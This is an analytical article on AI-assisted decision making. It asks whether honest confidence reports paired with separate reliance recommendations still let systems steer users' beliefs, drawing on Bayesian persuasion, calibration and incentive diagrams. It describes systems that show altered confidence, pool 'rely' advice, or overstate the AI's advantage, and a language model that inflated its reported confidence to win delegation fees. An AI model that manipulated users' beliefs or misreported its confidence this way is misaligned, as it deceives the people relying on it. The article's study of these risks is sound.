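# Whether openly labeled AI reliance recommendations merely relocate belief management

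## What is a reliance recommendation, and why separate it from the AI's confidence?

In AI-assisted decision making, a person makes the final decision with advice from an AI system. Judges in the United States see a computed risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and doctors see predictions of which patients need a closer look. The system often also shows a number for how confident it is. People interpret these numbers poorly, and some researchers have found that people decide better when the number shown is false. A rival design shows the system's actual confidence and adds a reliance recommendation, which is separate, openly labeled advice on whether to follow the AI in the case at hand. Critics doubt that this design fixes the problem with showing false numbers.

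### From the case to the final decision

In most experiments, the person first answers a question alone, such as naming the city shown in a photograph of a street. The system then shows its own answer, usually with a confidence report, which is its stated probability that this answer is right. Finally, the person keeps or changes the first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found this procedure in 20 of them. Researchers record the first answer because without it they can't tell a person who took the AI's advice from one who already agreed with it.

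An AI's confidence reports are calibrated when they match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of reports, since any single answer is either right or wrong. An AI that is right in 80% of all cases is perfectly calibrated if it reports 80% confidence every time, but those reports don't help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

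Reliance is how far a person follows the AI's answer, and it shows only where the two disagree. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define it as a conditional probability:

reliance = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

Suppose a screener and an AI each sort medical images into "refer" and "clear". On one type of image, the screener is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%. Their mistakes are independent, and nothing in an image shows which one is wrong when they disagree. Out of 100 such images, both are right on 48 and both are wrong on 8. They disagree on the other 44, where the AI is right on 32 and the screener on 12. A screener who never defers to the AI makes 60 right decisions, one who always defers makes 80, and one who tosses a coin over each disagreement averages 70.

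Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes perfect use of the available information. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than this ideal, and under-reliance means following it less often. In the example the ideal level is 100%, so every refusal is under-reliance. They separately measure the loss from following the AI at the right rate but on the wrong cases. The older way of scoring such experiments counts every wrong AI answer a person accepts as over-reliance and every right one they reject as under-reliance. By that count, the screener who always follows the AI over-relies on 20 images in 100, even though no policy available to the screener would do better.

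The screener may refuse to defer to the AI because they overestimate their own skill. Someone who believes they are right 85% of the time has no reason to defer to an AI that accurately reports 80% confidence.

### Displaying a false number because it works

One response is to change the confidence number people see. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used an optimization procedure to choose the number that would lead to the best final answer from the person.

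The researchers first built a user model, which learns to predict how a person will respond to what the AI shows. Paid online participants supplied several thousand decisions on four tasks: assigning a painting to an art period, recognizing an American city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit comments, and judging a person's income level from census data. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then revise their answer. They earned money for confidence in a right answer and lost money for confidence in a wrong one. They knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time but got no feedback on individual questions. The "AI" advice was actually the average judgment of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.

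About half of the time, people did not move their pointer, so the user model has two stages. The activation stage predicts the probability that a person moves the pointer, and the integration stage predicts how far they move it if they do. Each is a small neural network whose inputs include the person's first answer, the advice, and details such as age and sex.

The formula that alters the display has just two parameters, α and β. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 1.39. If the honest log-odds in favor of the AI's answer are L, the display shows the confidence that corresponds to

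α × L + β

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's confidence unaltered. Raising α makes displayed confidence climb faster. Raising β raises the minimum, so at α = 1 and β = 1 no answer appears with less than 73%, and the screener would see the AI's unaltered 80% as 92%. The AI's answer itself never changes. To choose the two values, Vodrahalli and colleagues fed the altered number into the user model, compared the predicted final answer with the truth, and adjusted α and β to reduce the error. They compared the truth only with the person's predicted answer, so the displayed number was not optimized for its own accuracy.

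That is a very pure form of belief management, choosing what to tell people for its effect on their beliefs and actions rather than for its accuracy.

Altering the advice improved accuracy in the experiments. The simulation had predicted a gain of 1.9 percentage points in final accuracy. For each task, 50 new American participants were randomly assigned to honest or altered advice, and accuracy was higher with altered advice on nearly all tasks. The user model had not been trained on data from British participants, but their accuracy still rose by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The gain for the two countries together was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

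The gain may partly reflect how good the adviser was. It was more accurate than the participants on every task, and much more accurate on paintings (90% against 64%). With an adviser that good, nearly anything that makes people follow it more will help, and the gains were larger on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. The user model also assumes that people's responses to advice don't change over time, which *Learning to Trust* (2026) gives reason to doubt. Its participants learned over repeated trials to correct for an AI's distorted confidence, even when the distortion reversed high and low confidence. A formula tuned on new users may therefore work less well for regular users.

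Other experiments found that false confidence does harm. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave participants an AI that was right 70% of the time and varied its average stated confidence. People improved on their own first answers by 11.9 points when the stated confidence was accurate, but by only 7.2 when it was inflated to 80%, because they accepted more wrong answers. Only about a quarter of those who saw the inflated numbers noticed. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles and found a gain of 20 points with calibrated confidence and 2 with miscalibrated confidence. This second result is weak evidence about the two-parameter formula, because the study's miscalibrated cases paired wrong answers with high confidence and right answers with low, whereas the formula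 inflates the numbers but keeps their order.

Even if the method helps people in some settings, it still gives them untrue information. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user". They describe their methods as "not currently suitable for practical use" and say that they wanted to show why designers should model the human side. Later in the same paper, however, they argue that such a system could be deployed with an accurate enough user model, and they compare the altered number to a nudge. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) continues this line of work. It adds a correction based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misweigh probabilities, to a calibrated model, and reports better decisions.

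### Moving the guidance out of the number

Separating the two leaves the AI's reported confidence unaltered and puts guidance on reliance in its own labeled layer. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed this design in response to the altered display, which they say "deliberately misleads the human on the AI model ability". They put recommendations to use or ignore the AI in a separate dashboard and leave the AI's output unchanged.

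The recommendations still come from studying people. Mozannar and colleagues first record when participants choose to use the AI and how they answer without it. An algorithm then searches for groups of similar cases where these habits reduce accuracy, and a language model describes each group in plain words. Users learn the resulting rules in a training session before they start. Keeping recommendations honest and separate from the AI's confidence does not guarantee better decisions. The method raised accuracy by 5.2% over no training when people looked for traffic lights in noisy images, but on multiple-choice questions the training had no effect, and showing the recommendations alone made people do worse.

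*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) gives the clearest reason for this separation in a footnote. The paper describes an assistant for predicting whether defendants will violate the terms of their release before trial. One component estimates the risk, and another decides whether to show the person that estimate. Noti and Chen could have trained the two as a single system, but they kept them apart partly to measure what the advising component contributes and partly to make the risk model more reliable. Training it alone rewards only accuracy, so it isn't trained to produce "biased assessments that aim to affect the human decision maker". A label on the screen would not provide this protection if both components were trained on one score based on people's final decisions.

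The component that carries the guidance is the reliance layer, and designers have given it three forms.

The plainest reliance recommendation is a sentence of advice. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated a person's chance of being right on a new case, using rules fitted to that person's earlier decisions, and compared it with the AI's chance. The screen then stated which of the two "might have a higher probability of making a correct decision", with both estimates and the AI's answer below. People who saw this were right 75.8% of the time, against 72.0% for people who saw only the AI's answer and its calibrated confidence. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.078). The screener would see such a sentence next to the honest 80%, stating that the AI is right more often on images of this type. Some systems give advice only sometimes.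 In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023), a model trained to predict whether the person will rely on the AI helps determine when a reliance cue is worth giving.

A reliance layer can also work without words, by choosing when to show the AI's answer. Ma and colleagues tested a version that hides the answer whenever the person is more likely than the AI to be right. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, formalize this choice. For each kind of case, they estimate how often people err with and without the AI's prediction. The value of showing the prediction is how much it lowers the error rate, and the best policy shows it where that value is positive and highest, up to a set limit. If the screener settles disagreements with the AI by coin toss, showing its answer lowers the error rate from 40% to 30%, a value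 of 10 percentage points. If the screener ignores the AI, the value is zero, however accurate the AI is. The value therefore depends on how people react to the prediction, so the policy needs records of people deciding both with and without it.

Withholding an answer can affect how people treat the next one. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, told participants that their financial adviser would give advice only selectively, then had it withhold advice at random. Compared with constant advice of the same quality, this led people who considered themselves experts to accept more of the advice they received. Acceptance tended to fall among the others.

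Finally, the layer may hand over the whole case, an approach researchers call learning to defer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes the standard version, in which a component called the rejector decides case by case whether a classifier or the human expert will answer, by comparing their chances of being right. On the screener's difficult images, the AI would decide and get 80 in 100 right, but the screener would lose the final say. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) therefore treats assistance, where a human makes every decision, as a fundamentally different problem from dividing the cases between human and machine.

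The relocation objection to this whole family of designs is that separation moves belief management into the reliance layer without ending it. The layer may be reaction-trained, meaning that its training score depends on what people do after they see its output, as the score of the two-parameter formula did. According to the objection, such a layer will learn to issue whatever recommendation leads people to the better-scoring decision, whether or not it accurately reflects when the AI should be followed. The layer then has what the literature calls a control incentive over people's beliefs, because influencing those beliefs is a means to a higher score. The AI still honestly reports 80% confidence, but the recommendation now influences people's decisions as the false 92% used to.

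## How can a recommendation change beliefs when the confidence report is honest?

It is not obvious how a recommendation could change a person's beliefs when the confidence report next to it is accurate and the person knows what the recommendation is for. Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. Their results show how a system can change what a rational person does without telling them anything false, and when an accurate confidence report prevents this.

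### Persuasion without lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a sender and a receiver. The receiver has to choose an action without knowing some fact that determines whether the action is a good one. Both start from the same prior, the probability they give that fact before any message arrives. The sender then commits to a signaling rule, which sets how likely each message is if the fact is true and if it is false. The receiver knows the rule. She sees the message, updates her belief by Bayes's rule, and takes the action that is best for her given the new belief. The sender cannot depart from the rule once the evidence is in, so he can influence her only through his choice of rule.

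In their example, the sender is a prosecutor who wants convictions and the receiver is a judge who wants correct verdicts. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, yet a well-chosen investigation leads the judge to convict 60% of all defendants, even though she knows the prosecutor designed it to increase convictions.

The same numbers apply to a reliance layer. Suppose an AI proposes a diagnosis in each of 100 hard cases and is right in 30. A doctor can act on the diagnosis or order a further test. She gains one point for acting on a right diagnosis and loses one for acting on a wrong one, and ordering the test counts as zero, so she follows the AI only if it is at least 50% likely to be right. If she can't tell the cases apart, she orders the test every time. Now add a layer whose data identify the 30 right diagnoses, and suppose the vendor scores this layer by how often doctors follow the AI.

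Showing "rely" on every case would achieve nothing, because the doctor would learn nothing from it. Showing "rely" only on the right diagnoses would get the AI followed 30 times. The layer can do better by showing "rely" on all 30 right diagnoses and also on a share q of the 70 wrong ones. The doctor's belief on seeing the word is then

Pr(AI right | "rely") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

This stays at or above 50% if q is at most 3/7. At 3/7, the word appears on 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses, and the doctor follows the AI in 60 of 100 cases. Economists call it pooling when one message covers both good and bad cases. More generally, if the AI is right with probability p and the user needs a probability of at least t, pooling can get the user to follow the AI in a share p/t of cases, or in all of them if p is above t. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with a rational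 receiver gives the sender more.

No message here is false. The doctor understands "rely" to mean that the AI has an even chance of being right, and it does. But she does no better with the advice than with no layer at all, because she wins 30 points and loses 30. Honest labels would have given her 30 points. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who tells some customers that a car is not for them, which earns him just enough credibility to sell it to the rest.

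If the vendor scored the layer by the doctor's own points, honest labels would beat pooled ones, 30 to 0. Pooling raises the layer's score only when that score diverges from the user's interests, and later sections discuss which training scores do. They can diverge even when the sender isn't selfish. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a financial adviser who cares about a client's long-term returns while the client considers only short-term ones. Each of two stocks is equally likely to have low, moderate or high short-term returns, and only the moderate kind does well in the long run. If the adviser reveals everything, the client picks the stock with the highest short-term return and gets a good long-term stock a third of the time. Revealing nothing works no better. But the adviser can recommend the moderate stock whenever there is exactly one and otherwise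 pick at random. The client then has reason to follow the advice and gets a good long-term stock five times in nine. A reliance layer trained to raise final accuracy would be in the adviser's position if its users also cared about other things, such as speed or who gets the blame.

### Why informing and recommending are hard to tell apart

The layer in this example sends recommendations, while other senders might send percentages, test results or reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, whatever messages a sender uses, a rule that only recommends actions can lead to the same actions in the same circumstances, and the receiver will be willing to follow it.

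The proof replaces all the messages that lead the receiver to one action with a single recommendation of that action. Since the action was best for her after each of the original messages, it is still best when she knows only that one of them applied. Suppose the doctor sees honest confidence reports of 90% on 10 cases, 60% on 25, 20% on 30 and 0% on 35. She acts on the AI's answer in the first 35 cases and orders tests for the rest. If the system replaces the two higher numbers with "rely" and the two lower ones with "do not rely", the AI is right in 24 of the 35 "rely" cases, or 69%, and she does exactly what she did before.

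A recommendation therefore also gives people information. Dughmi and Xu note that a signal in this theory has no meaning beyond the beliefs it produces, so the word "rely" on the 60 pooled cases is equivalent to a displayed "50%". This supports part of the relocation objection, because guidance that a designer moves from the number into a labeled box still affects what people believe about the AI.

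*The Recommendation Principle in Information Design* (Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano, 2025) shows when recommendations can replace every other kind of message. If a receiver's choice depends only on her updated belief and her own type, they can do so if and only if the beliefs that support each action form a convex set. This means that if she would take an action at two different beliefs, she would also take it at any belief between them. A doctor who follows the AI at 60% and at 90% will also follow it at 75%, so she meets the condition. The condition fails for a doctor who consults a colleague only when the number is near 50%. She decides alone at 5% and at 95%, but if both cases produced the same message, "decide alone", her belief would be 50% and she would consult the colleague.

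They also show that when users differ in ways the sender can't see, the recommendation has to be a plan with an instruction for each type of user, such as "rely if you are a novice, otherwise decide for yourself". A single word can't convey such a plan, but an honest percentage lets each user compare it with her own threshold. This is a good reason to keep the number on the screen even alongside a recommendation.

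In *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021) already apply this theory to advice for people whom an algorithm assesses. In their example, a bank keeps its credit-scoring formula secret but discloses the rule it uses to recommend actions, such as paying off debt, to applicants. Applicants follow the advice because it is their best choice given what it reveals about the formula. Harris and colleagues prove that neither side is worse off on average and that the bank can be much better off.

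### What an honest number prevents

Calibration alone does not stop pooling. If the display shows a calibrated but uniform 30% on the 100 hard cases, the layer can still get users to follow the AI on 60 of them. Pooling could also happen through the displayed confidence alone, since showing 50% on the 60 pooled cases and 0% on the other 40 would be perfectly calibrated too.

Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, show how far a forecaster can depart from the true probabilities and still be calibrated. In their example, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 80%, so an honest forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who blurs these into 60% and 40% also passes a calibration test, since it rains on 60% of the days with the higher forecast. One who exaggerates them to 100% and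 0% fails. In the long run, calibration allows a forecaster to merge different true probabilities into their average, but not to push them further apart. If the penalty for failing the test is large enough, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can do as well by such merging as Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender without committing to the rule, because a good track record takes the place of that commitment.

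A system can also learn to do this from data. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that looks for the predictor that most benefits the sender, subject to a weaker form of calibration. The average prediction must match the average outcome among the cases where the prediction leads a person to a given action. People who take such predictions at face value can't improve their results by consistently swapping one action for another. The paper's examples are public-spirited, such as a government agency that uses agricultural forecasts to influence what farmers plant.

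To rule out pooling, the display has to reflect everything in the layer's data that bears on whether the AI is right in the case at hand. If it shows 100% on the 30 right diagnoses and 0% on the others, a "rely" next to 0% persuades no rational doctor, and she follows the AI 30 times. For a displayed confidence c, the condition is

Pr(AI right | c, "rely") = Pr(AI right | c) = c

The second equality is calibration, and the first holds only if the layer has no information about the AI's correctness beyond what the display conveys.

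Real confidence reports fall somewhere between a flat 30% and certainty. The formula p/t, applied to each group of cases with the same displayed number, gives the most that a layer with perfect knowledge could achieve:

| Calibrated display on the 100 hard cases | Most cases in which the doctor follows the AI |
|---|---|
| 30% on all 100 | 60 |
| 48% on 50 cases, 12% on the other 50 | 60 |
| 80% on 25 cases, about 13% on the other 75 | 45 |
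| 100% on 30 cases, 0% on the other 70 | 30 |

The second display is more informative than the first but doesn't limit the layer any further. Both of its numbers are below the doctor's threshold, so the layer can add wrong diagnoses to each group's "rely" cases until only 50% of them are correct. A more detailed display limits pooling only when it moves some cases above the threshold. Designers who count on an honest number to restrain the layer therefore need to give the confidence model all the data about the AI's correctness that they give the layer.

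One such piece of data is the user's own first answer. In the earlier screener example, the AI was right on 80% of all images but on only 73% of those where it and the screener disagreed. A layer that takes the screener's answer as an input can detect this difference, but a confidence report computed from the image alone can't reflect it.

### What the number leaves out

To decide whether to follow the AI, a user has to compare the AI's chance of being right with their own. Even a perfect confidence report gives only the AI's chance.

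Suppose the display shows an honest 80% on each of 100 images, and the AI is right on 80% of every kind of image among them. A more experienced screener is right 90% of the time on 70 of these images and 70% of the time on the other 30, but she doesn't know which are which. Her average is 84%, so she keeps her own answers. A recommendation layer with records of her past mistakes can identify the 30 images where the AI is better. If the vendor scores the layer by how often people follow the AI, it can show "rely" on those 30 and on 30 of the others. Her accuracy over these 60 images averages 80%, the same as the AI's, so she has no reason to refuse.

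This repeats the 30%-to-60% example, except that the fact at issue is which of the two is better on a given image. The honest 80% does not prevent this. Her final accuracy is 84%, the same as with no advice, whereas honest recommendations would have raised it to 87%. A display that included an honest estimate of her own accuracy on each image would close this gap. Ma and colleagues tested a sentence of advice that came with both estimates, so a user could check the recommendation against them.

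Users also have private knowledge, which works in their favor. Pooling at full strength leaves the doctor exactly at her threshold, where slight evidence against the diagnosis can change her mind. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend their model to receivers with private information and find that the sender can no longer predict exactly how they will respond to a given message. A layer that pools right up to the threshold would fail to persuade some of these users, unless a user model could predict what they know.

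So far we have assumed that the doctor reads the number correctly and uses it. Many people do neither, and the display has no effect on someone who ignores the number. If half of the doctors understand the recommendations but ignore a display that shows 100% and 0%, then with pooling, doctors follow the AI in 45% of cases instead of 30%.

Usable information makes this more precise by measuring how much a message improves the predictions of a particular kind of reader. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) uses it to study how online sellers' product listings influence AI shopping agents, but the measure also applies to human readers. An encrypted English sentence contains as much information about its French translation as the plain sentence does, but a translation program can't use it. Similarly, an honest confidence report of 80% may contain everything a user needs and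 still be of little use to someone who doesn't know how to weigh it against their own judgment. A recommendation can make that information usable, which is the best argument for having a reliance layer. But the people it helps most are also the least able to notice when it doesn't match the reported confidence.

### The cost of overruling a recommendation

A recommendation can also change what people do without changing their beliefs. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who is penalized more for a mistake if it went against the algorithm's advice. For example, a judge who releases a defendant the algorithm recommended jailing may face a public backlash if that defendant commits a crime. Institutions can create the same pressure through audits. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive this extra penalty from loss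 aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, if people treat the recommended action as their reference point.

In their model, jailing someone who would have caused no trouble costs C, and releasing someone who reoffends or fails to appear costs D. Without a recommendation, the judge should release a defendant whenever the risk is at most C / (C + D). If the algorithm recommends jail, a wrong release costs an extra amount E, and the threshold drops to

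C / (C + D + E)

When all three costs are equal, the risk level above which the judge jails a defendant falls from 50% to 33%. A judge who is certain that a defendant's risk is 40% would therefore jail them with the recommendation but release them without it. With the recommendation, the judge's decisions also depend less on what only the judge can observe, such as how the defendant answers questions in court.

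The doctor's case changes in the same way. If ignoring a "rely" that turns out to be right loses her an additional point, she will follow the AI whenever it is at least 33% likely to be right. Pooling can then lead her to follow the AI in 90 of the 100 hard cases, compared with at most 60 when only her beliefs could change. An honest display gives little protection here, because when the screen shows an honest 40%, she would order the test if there were no recommendation but follow the AI if the screen also shows "rely".

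This is a theoretical model, and the size of the extra penalty for overruling a recommendation will vary with the workplace. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright (2023), who isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that recommendations change how judges weigh risk. They propose that the algorithm issue recommendations less often when overruling them carries a high penalty, and that it have a neutral option for cases where it is unsure. A neutral message still indicates that the risk is intermediate, and it leaves the person free to decide without a penalty.

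Separating the recommendation from the confidence report is also difficult in this model because people can read a score as a recommendation. A doctor may take a high risk score as an instruction to order a test, and McLaughlin and Spiess find the same excessive compliance when the system shows only the score. They argue that withholding some scores could improve decisions, even though it removes information.

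### Confidence reports as guidance

Doula and colleagues (2026) extend the case that a number is also guidance. In *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they argue that designers should treat decision support as a repeated game. In each round, the interface shows an answer with a signal of uncertainty, and the user either accepts the answer or spends effort verifying it. Over many rounds, users settle into a policy, such as accepting whenever the uncertainty looks low. The displayed uncertainty and the accompanying feedback and rewards all shape that policy.

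*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) reports a pilot study of 180 participants that kept the rule behind the uncertainty signals fixed and added feedback on each item and a scoring rule for the user. People verified more often, and blind acceptance of wrong answers fell by roughly half. Reliance therefore changed considerably under the same signaling rule. The study can't show what a different signaling rule would have done. Because feedback and scoring were added together, it also can't show which of them mattered more.

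If Doula and colleagues are right, no design can confine guidance to the reliance layer, because an honest confidence report also teaches people when to follow the AI. A designer can still train the two parts on different objectives. A confidence model trained only for accuracy influences reliance, but that influence doesn't improve its training score, whereas a layer scored by what people do next can score higher by changing their behavior. Noti and Chen made this separation by training their risk model on its own.

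Arghal and colleagues show what can happen without that division. In their model, an AI agent collects a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, and it reports how confident it is. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If users believed every report, they would blame bad luck when the agent failed after reporting high confidence, so it could inflate its confidence without hurting its reputation. When they put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. By their calculation, this reporting destroys 68% of the gains from delegation. Users who understood exactly how the agent distorts its reports could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the rest.

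## When does training on human reactions reward steering beliefs?

The AI agent in *The Confidence Game* inflated its confidence because it earned a fee from every user who believed it. A reliance layer earns no fees, but if it is reaction-trained, its training score can have the same effect by rewarding steering. Steering is influence on people's beliefs or choices that raises the score whether or not it helps them. Researchers at DeepMind and several universities have developed a kind of diagram for checking, before training, whether a score rewards steering.

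### Following the arrows from choice to score

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as boxes joined by arrows. One box is the system's choice, one is its score, and the others are facts about the world, such as what a user believes. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to find control incentives. They prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over a variable if and only if the arrows lead from the choice to that variable and on to the score:

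choice → variable → score

The path may pass through other boxes, but both halves of it have to exist. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would gain if its opponent resigned at once, but may have no way to make that happen. If it has no way, it has no control incentive over the resignation. The other half is missing when the system changes something that doesn't affect its score. If that thing is a belief, the change is side-effect influence, which the system causes but isn't rewarded for causing.

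Both papers use the example of a social media feed trained to maximize clicks. The posts it selects affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect what the user clicks on, so opinions lie on the path from posts to clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict, in which case the feed can get more clicks by selecting posts that stir strong emotions.

The formal definition compares two expected scores. One is the score the system gets from its best policy. The other is the score it would get if the variable X alone took the value it would have had under a different choice d, while everything else stayed the same. There is a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, some d makes these differ:

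E[score with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[score]

A path in the diagram shows only that such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives and that it requires knowing what affects what. It also assumes a system capable enough to find the best policy.

### The path through the user's beliefs

The altered confidence display that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested has this diagram:

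α and β → displayed confidence → user's belief → final answer → score

The displayed number and the user's belief both lie on the path, so there can be a control incentive over both. (In their method, a user model stood in for the user while they tuned α and β. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, argue that a system optimized against a model of past reactions can still influence real people in a goal-directed way.)

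Now suppose the designer leaves the confidence report honest and adds a reliance layer, which the vendor trains on final answers:

recommendation → user's belief → final answer → score

The confidence report still affects the user's belief, but no arrow leads from the recommendation to the report. Separation therefore removes the control incentive over the displayed confidence but not the one over the user's belief. This is the most exact form of the relocation objection.

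Carey and colleagues observe that the incentive in the social media example exists only if posts influence opinions and opinions influence the score. They see little that can be done about the posts' influence on opinions, so they change the score. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a reliance layer, because a recommendation that influenced nobody would be useless.

When overruling the AI carries an extra penalty, the recommendation can also affect a person's final answer without changing their beliefs. A remedy that only protects beliefs would not prevent this.

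However, a path may exist and carry no influence, for example when the display already gives a rational user all the information the layer has. Finding a path is therefore only a reason to check numerically whether it carries any. If the diagram is correct, it is reassuring to find no path.

### Why a layer would overstate the AI's advantage

Consider again the screener who is right on 60% of images, working with an AI that is right on 80%. The layer displays the AI's advantage over her in percentage points, and the true advantage is 20. When the two disagree, suppose she follows the AI with a probability equal to the displayed advantage divided by 40. If the layer displays 0 or less, she never follows it. Her final accuracy is then

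60% + 20 points × (displayed advantage / 40)

If the layer displays the AI's true advantage of 20, she follows the AI in half of their disagreements and is right 70% of the time. If it displays 40, she always follows the AI and is right 80% of the time. A layer scored on final accuracy will therefore learn to display 40 next to an accurate confidence report of 80%.

This meets the formal definition of a control incentive, because the score would drop from 80% to 70% if the display stayed at 40 but the screener held the belief she would have formed on seeing 20.

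Suppose the vendor instead scores the layer on how close the displayed advantage is to the true one. The best display is then 20. It still leads the screener to follow the AI more often than she would without it, but the score would be the same if she ignored it, so this is side-effect influence. If people became more skeptical and followed the AI with a probability of the displayed advantage divided by 60, this layer would still display 20, while the earlier one would learn to display 60.

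The overstatement doesn't depend on how large the true advantage is. If the AI were better by only 2 points, displaying 40 would raise the screener's accuracy to 62%, compared with 60.1% for displaying the truth, so the layer would still display 40. If the AI were worse than the screener, the layer would display 0 or less. The displayed number looks like a measurement but has become a recommendation with two values, "follow" and "don't follow". It correctly indicates who is better, but no longer by how much.

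The overstatement is rewarded because the screener reacts too weakly to the truth, as real users often do. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models. They gave the AI's information about a quarter of the weight a rational person would. In a simulation, correcting this underweighting raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with the stronger model, GPT-4o, and by almost nothing with the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8b. The reward for pushing trust upward may therefore be modest.

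An accuracy score can also reward pushing trust down. In the model of Kong and colleagues, people may fail to notice that the AI's evidence overlaps with their own, and so count the shared part twice. Suppose a worker already knows half of the AI's evidence but treats all of it as new. By their formulas, if the AI's evidence is half as strong as hers, she is most accurate when she gives it two-thirds of its face value. If it is one and a half times as strong, she should give it double. A layer trained on her accuracy would then learn to understate the weaker AI's strength and overstate the stronger one's, which would improve her accuracy but give her an inaccurate picture of the AI.

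### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Scoring the layer on its predictions removes the incentive to steer beliefs only if its display can't affect what it predicts. On any single case, the display seems unable to affect the AI's advantage over a person, since the AI's answer and the person's first answer both exist before any recommendation appears. But over months, a screener who is repeatedly told that the AI is better may stop practicing and get worse, which would increase the AI's advantage. The diagram would then contain a new path from the display to the score, through the screener's skill.

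Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, works out what happens in such cases. Forecasters are often paid by a proper scoring rule, which gives them the highest expected reward for reporting the probability they actually believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event. Chan considers a forecast p̂ that pulls the true probability p toward itself:

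new probability = α × p̂ + (1 − α) × p

Here α measures the strength of the pull and is unrelated to the α of the confidence display. Chan proves that with any such pull and any strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecast is best only if the event is certain, impossible or exactly 50% likely. Suppose the rule penalizes squared error, α is 0.2, and the event would otherwise have a 70% chance. The best forecast is then about 77%, which raises the actual chance to about 71%. Exaggerating improves the expected score because it makes the outcome slightly easier to predict, as with the emotional users of the social media feed.

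Better scoring rules can reduce this problem in simple cases. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) look for forecasts that remain accurate after people react to them. If an event has only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on it, they can construct rules under which the best-scoring forecast is arbitrarily close to one that remains accurate. They show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. A vendor that scored its layer on how well it forecasts whether the user's final decision will be right would face the problem of influencing what it forecasts from the start, because the recommendation directly affects that decision.

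### An honest predictor inside a steering system

A component can predict accurately and have no incentive to influence anyone, yet be part of a system that does have such an incentive. Kenton and colleagues discuss such a case, which comes from an objection the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019 to inferring incentives from these diagrams.

The example here is the actor-critic system, a standard design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each available action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. This action changes the state of the world, and that state determines the reward. The critic's score depends on how closely its estimate matched the reward that followed, while the actor's score is the critic's estimate for the chosen action.

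The actor-critic system as a whole selects actions for their effect on the world. A diagram can miss this if it shows the critic as the only decision-maker because the actor just follows its advice. In that diagram, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's estimate to its score, so the critic has no control incentive over them under the criterion of Everitt and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues attribute the mistake to the diagram, which should have two decision-makers, while the criterion covers only diagrams with one. If the actor and critic are merged into a single decision-maker, the path from action to world to reward reappears, and so does the control incentive.

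A vendor could build a reliance layer in the same way. One component predicts the screener's final accuracy for each possible display. It predicts 70% if she sees 20 and 80% if she sees 40. Its training rewards only accurate predictions, and both of these are accurate. A second component picks the display with the highest predicted accuracy, so the screener sees 40. An auditor who tested only the predictor would find nothing wrong.

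Giacchetta and colleagues' method has a similar structure, but it can only show or hide the AI's prediction, so it can't overstate anything. How much harm a predictor of reactions can do therefore depends on what the rest of the system can display.

### Advisers who plan around other advice

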